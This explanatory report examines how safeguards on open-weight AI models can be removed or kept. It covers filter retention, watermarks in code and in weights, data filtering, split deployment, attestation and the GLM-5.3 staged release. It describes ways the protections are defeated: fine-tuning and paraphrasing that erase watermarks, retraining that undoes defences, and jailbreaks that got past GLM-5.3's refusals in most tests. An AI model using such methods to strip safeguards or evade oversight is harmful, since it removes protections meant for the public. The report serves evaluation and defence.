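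According to its second recital, the chapter concerns models, not the systems people build from them, but developers should still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, "other software into which the model may be integrated", because this software can affect how well safeguards work. A developer might cite the recital as a reason to count a filter that deployers are likely to add. But it is also a reason to count deployments without a filter, since a developer who publishes weights can easily foresee that some people will run them without one.

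Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the developer releases and distributes the model, and gives fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking as examples. Its list of possible safeguards includes input and output filters, as well as tools that other companies can use to reduce risk, so publishing a guard model could count. But the list only gives examples, and a filter that works on a hosted service may not be robust enough for a model that anyone can download.

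Measure 5.1 doesn't mention people leaving a filter out, but other parts of the chapter cover similar cases. Measure 4.1 tells developers to leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, partly because safeguards might be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". Deactivation covers much of what this report means by removal. One appendix requires developers to consider the same three possibilities when they test safeguards, and another lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" as a source of risk.

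Several of the chapter's reporting requirements match entries in the template. Developers must give the EU's AI Office a report that compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. They must also explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, and describe the conditions under which their justification for the release would no longer hold. For a removable wrapper, an obvious condition to include would be the appearance of a popular copy of the model with the wrapper removed.

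The chapter allows developers to estimate risk in words, scores or numbers, and one of its examples multiplies a range of probabilities by a range of financial damage. Reporting P as a range would be consistent with this. The chapter also lists "asymmetric impact" as a feature of some systemic risks, meaning that a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage, and an average like P is least useful for these risks.

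The chapter doesn't require a retention rate. A developer could follow it without estimating how many deployers keep a filter running, as long as the safety margin allowed for the possibility that many don't. Outsiders may also see little of the result, because developers have to publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared the code with the safety frameworks of eight developers. It found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which suggests that some major open-weight developers had more left to do than others. Z.ai has since published a framework with Concordia AI.

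### Where P fits in a release decision

The release zones in the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai work as follows:

| Zone | Remaining risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions | Publishes the weights, with documentation, basic safety practices and monitoring of reported effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with safeguards by the developer and hosting platforms | Releases in stages, limits access to vetted users, or hosts the model while deciding whether to publish the weights |
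| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line for a particular danger | Suspends or postpones the release |

Tse and colleagues recommend choosing a zone by overall judgement, and give no formula. The judgement is based on the conditions in which people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm. The first two factors resemble r and w, since they concern where controls will be running and who will cause harm without them.

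A high P can't move a model from yellow to green, because the green zone requires acceptable risk even from uncensored versions. P is more useful after a developer has established that the stripped model is acceptable and still needs to know how much a guard would protect ordinary users.

Under the framework, developers should also report residual risk estimates in a way that reflects their greater uncertainty for open-weight models than for models behind a controlled API. The same P can also leave more harm with each new model, as the harm expected without the wrapper grows.

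A developer in the yellow zone can get the full benefit of a wrapper for a while. While the developer hosts the model and keeps the filter on, r is 1 for every group, and the invented wrapper has a P of 0.8. Once the weights are public, the developer no longer controls r. If people then behave as in the first example, P falls to 0.456, and the total harm expected without the wrapper probably rises because malicious users can now tamper with the model. A developer who has advertised a P of 0.8 should withdraw that figure before publishing the weights.

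## Making protection harder to remove and checking that it is

Making a filter more accurate doesn't protect against people who never run it, so a developer whose discounted figure is too low may need a different kind of protection. The developer can train the protection into the weights so that every download includes it, keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or keep control of part of the running system.

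The formula for P gives a rough idea of the possible gains if r now stands for the share of use in which the protection is intact. Suppose a safeguard in the weights stops only 60% of harmful answers but stays in place unless someone tampers with the model. If only lone malicious users remove it, the harm shares from the first worked example give P = (0.5 + 0.3) × 0.6 = 0.48, slightly better than the 0.456 for a removable filter that blocks 80%. If lone malicious users cause 90% of the harm, P is only 0.06, but it would rise to 0.33 if the safeguard survived in half of their use. Protection against the worst harms therefore depends almost entirely on resistance to tampering.

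### Watermarks in the code and in the weights

Researchers have built text watermarks both as wrappers and as model-level safeguards, so the two approaches are easy to compare. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text that a detector with the right key can find. It can help a platform or an investigator recognise text from a particular model, but it doesn't block anything.

In a common method called KGW, the generation code uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token before picking one. A bonus of 2 makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely, relative to a red one, as it would otherwise be. The detector rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens:

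z = (green tokens − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 has a z of 4.9, which would very rarely happen by chance.

This kind of watermark is a decoding constraint, so it depends on the deployer's code. Someone who loads the weights with ordinary software gets unmarked text without removing anything.

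A developer can put the watermark in the weights by training a copy of the model to imitate the watermarked system's output. The copy then favours green tokens even with ordinary generation code, but it learns the pattern imperfectly. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a detector ranked a marked text above an unmarked one. For a weak watermark, the rate fell from 99% when the generation code applied the watermark to 84% with the trained copy. A stronger watermark restored the rate to 99% but made the text less fluent.

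OpenMark trains the detector alongside the model, so the detector tests for the pattern the model actually learned. OpenMark also trains the model to keep the pattern after simulated changes to its weights.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, took a different approach for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They trained three secretly chosen experts to favour green tokens. To check a text, the developer runs it through its own copy of the model, finds where those experts would have acted, and counts the green tokens that follow.

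The table shows the share of marked texts that each detector caught, with thresholds set to flag about 1% of unmarked texts. The OpenMark figures are for Llama 3 8B, and the WoE figures are for OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, in that order.

| Change to the model | OpenMark | WoE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95.3%, 91.6% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 79% to 91% | 89.5%, 86.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 43% after 300 steps, 17% after 1,500 | 60.4%, 65.5% after 1,000 steps |
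| Equal blend with the unmarked original | 28% | Not tested |
| Training another model on its output | – | 79.2%, 81.1% |

The fine-tuning results aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different models and training data. Both watermarks mostly survived compression, which matters because many people download compressed copies. OpenMark did much worse after fine-tuning on ordinary mathematics or programming examples. A business could therefore erase most of the watermark while adapting the model for legitimate work.

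Someone can often evade detection without changing the weights by having another language model rewrite the text. One rewrite lowered OpenMark's detection rate to 32% and WoE's to 34.9% and 57.0%. WoE also missed about half of the marked texts that were only 100 tokens long.

WoE lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points across eight models and made their text somewhat less predictable to a language model, a sign of lower fluency. OpenMark lowered scores on four standard tests by less than half a point, but an agent built on a watermarked model lost 8.4% of its accuracy.

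WoE also relies on the original, unmarked weights staying private. Otherwise an attacker could compare the two versions to find the altered experts, or use the unmarked one. A developer who has already published a model can't protect it by releasing a watermarked version later.

Training a watermark into the weights helps most with deployers who run the model unmodified. To support a stronger claim, a developer should report the lowest detection rate after fine-tuning, blending and rewriting, along with the length of the texts and the false-alarm rate on human writing.

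### Whether the law requires marks to survive

The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. A voluntary code, published on 10 June 2026, explains how to comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), most signatories will need at least two kinds of mark: digitally signed metadata, where the file format allows it, and an imperceptible watermark, except on texts under 200 tokens. The Act's marking requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December.

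The code requires marks to withstand ordinary changes, such as cropping and paraphrasing, and deliberate attempts to remove them. A watermark could pass a test of such changes to the content and still disappear when someone fine-tunes the model.

An earlier draft of the code dealt more directly with open-weight models. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the draft suggested encoding marks in these models' weights during training and recommended terms of service that prohibit removing watermarks. In the final version, a provider may rely on marking built into someone else's model but remains responsible for compliance. Developers of the underlying models can also sign the code. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice Explained* notes that it is open to organisations that the marking duty doesn't directly bind.

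A business that builds a product on an open-weight model therefore has to mark its output even if the download contains no watermark. If it relies on a watermark in the weights, it should test that watermark again after fine-tuning.

California's AI Transparency Act (Senate Bill 942, 2024) covers systems that generate images, video or audio and have more than a million monthly users. A developer that licenses such a system to another company must require by contract that the company preserve the system's ability to add hidden disclosures to content. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. A 2025 amendment, Assembly Bill 853, extends the law to websites that offer models for download. From 2027, these websites may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the required disclosures.

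California requires marking to survive licensing but relies on contracts and revocation to achieve this. Revoking a licence doesn't delete anyone's copy of the weights. These laws should raise the retention rate among businesses that regulators can find, but an evaluator shouldn't assume the same effect on people who run a model privately.

### A protection that failed after one round of retraining

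Some protections in a model's weights are meant to prevent a particular use, whereas watermarks identify the model's output. Artists and others can already make their pictures harder for AI tools to edit by adding tiny, nearly invisible changes before posting them. In *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (October 2026), Kang, Park and Ahn trained an image model so that such changes would work better against it, and tested the result.

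Researchers altered Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder, which compresses a picture into numbers and turns the numbers back into a picture. The altered model should reconstruct a protected picture as a high-contrast pattern and an unprotected picture as usual.

The researchers then attacked their own defence by retraining the encoder on 73 Monet paintings to reconstruct protected pictures normally. They measured protection as the visible difference between edits of a protected picture and edits of its clean copy. The original model scored 0.225, so they considered the defence gone once the score fell to that level. An epoch is one pass through the attacker's training pictures.

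| Version of the defence | Score before the attack | Score after 20 epochs | Epochs until removed | Fidelity on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective training only | 0.751 | 0.118 | 1 | 30.9 dB |
| With short simulated attacks in training | 0.764 | 0.107 | 1 | 29.8 dB |
| With long simulated attacks in training | 0.743 | 0.622 | More than 20 | 25.7 dB |

Before the attack, the three versions looked about equally good. A developer who had tested only the released model would have had no reason to choose the third, and might have rejected it for its lower picture quality. It scored 5.2 decibels below the first version, which means roughly three times as much squared error in reconstructed pictures. Everyone who uses the third version gets the lower quality, including people who never asked for the protection.

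Kang and colleagues warn that developers who don't test resistance to tampering overstate what a defence can do. Someone who posts pictures because they trust an exaggerated promise is worse off than someone who knows the protection is fragile. They apply the warning to their own result, which they call "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

Even the delay may be shorter than the table suggests. The attack changed only the encoder, and the researchers didn't design an attack specifically to defeat the long-horizon defence. In a second run, the final score was 0.495 instead of 0.622. The researchers also assume that attackers can't get unprotected versions of the altered parts. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 is already public, so anyone could swap the original autoencoder back in without training. The defence could help only with a new model that the developer releases solely in protected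 form.

### Keeping knowledge out of the model

Retraining can undo a learned behaviour quickly, but teaching a model a subject absent from its training data takes more work. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments tested whether filtering the training data could therefore make protection harder to remove. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed material related to biological threats from the data for some of them.

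A keyword list did most of the filtering. The simplest version of the filter removed every document that contained at least two of the listed terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A more selective version used a small classifier to review flagged documents in the final stage and kept the ones that looked harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filters also removed some harmless biology material.

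The standard test of this knowledge has four options per question, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models that had received only later protective training. Casper and colleagues reported that outside testers had confirmed resistance to at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning for defences added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, although it quickly undid the protective training in the others.

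The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many skilled developers could afford to rent. Filtering therefore slows tampering and requires the attacker to collect suitable training material, but it doesn't keep the knowledge from a well-funded group.

Filtering also fails in a simpler way, because a model that lacks certain facts can still use a passage that contains them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A person could supply the relevant text by pasting it into the prompt or connecting the model to a search tool.

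An external filter would still matter if a company ran a model trained on filtered data as a research assistant with web access. A guard model could check the retrieved pages and the final answer, and it would protect against a hostile user of that service even though the main model's training could not. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right page could also read it without the model's help. But nobody appears to have tested how much worse a large model is at finding and using the right sources when it lacks knowledge of the field.

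Circuit breaking, a training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of a harmful subject, did stop the models from using passages supplied in the prompt. Combining it with data filtering gave the best results overall. Every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge should therefore test it with and without the information in the prompt, both before and after fine-tuning.

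Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it works for whole scientific fields, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity and not for some narrow topics. It may be hard to apply to hacking because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer who discovers the problem in a finished model would have to train a new one. Tse and colleagues mention that developers could instead train certain abilities into separate modules and withhold those modules at release, but researchers have shown this only at small scale.

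### Keeping part of the running system

A developer can also withhold some of what is needed to run the model. The methods below lose some of the benefits of open weights, and Casper and colleagues treat the first three as possible steps toward a full release.

In split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the others. The model doesn't work without the server, so the developer can cut off abusive accounts. Generation is slower because the two machines have to communicate for every token. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, communication alone would add 25 seconds to a 500-token answer.

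The attacker tries to rebuild the missing layers or train replacements that behave like them. In studies of small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small private portion. Researchers don't yet know how the difficulty grows with model size or the share of the model kept private. To test a claim about split deployment, a developer should give a red team the public layers and normal access to the server, then report how much effort the team needed to build a working substitute.

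Hardware locking ties a model to approved, secure chips. It makes copying harder for anyone without such a chip, but it also shuts out honest users with ordinary machines and developers who can't afford the infrastructure. A tester should try to run the model on an unapproved machine and to extract usable weights from an approved one.

Encrypted inference uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes the model in encrypted form, and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. Users must therefore send each request to the developer, who could refuse to encrypt harmful ones. Current systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while even the *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion. A developer who proposes this for a large language model should first show that it can produce an answer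 in a reasonable time.

Remote attestation is more practical when a company hosts the model, because it is then used to check a filter rather than to hide the weights. When the company's server starts, a secure chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the company can't copy. The model's developer or a customer compares this fingerprint with that of the approved software, which includes the filter. If the company has removed the filter, the fingerprints won't match.

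Attestation makes it harder for a hosting company to drop a filter quietly. It could also supply the retention rates that evaluators usually lack, at least for companies that take part. It doesn't stop people who run the weights themselves from removing the filter, and a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the filter is effective. A company could attest one server and send its customers' requests to another, so the check has to cover the connection each customer uses. Testers should switch off the filter, change its threshold and redirect some traffic, and confirm that the check fails each time.

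### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a staged release

Staged release lets a developer keep control of a model for a limited time. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, gave trusted partners access and withheld the weights. Cornelißen reports in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the company wanted to strengthen the model's safeguards because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. On ExploitBench, one of the cybersecurity tests in the model card, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that this followed two extra weeks of safety evaluation.

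ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying the release of weights on safety grounds. Concordia wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't disinterested. The article also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks, which is the only one of the three that is in the weights.

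The trained refusals don't seem to have held up well. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic can surround its hosted models with filters that nobody can impose on downloaded weights, so the contrast may reflect the type of release as well as the quality of the training.

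Z.ai's licence adds little protection after release. It requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. The model's size probably does more to limit private use, since Cornelißen says it needs at least 217 GB to run.

The delay made misuse harder for everyone outside the partner group, but only for two weeks, so its value depends on what happened in that time. Anthropic's earlier limited release of Claude Mythos Preview helped trusted partners find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A similar count for GLM-5.3, especially of vulnerabilities that partners fixed before 28 August, would be good evidence that the delay helped. Developers should also state in advance which test results would make them postpone or cancel the release, and afterwards publish what they changed between stages.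 If no result could have changed the plan, the staged release gave defenders extra time but didn't test whether the weights were safe to publish.
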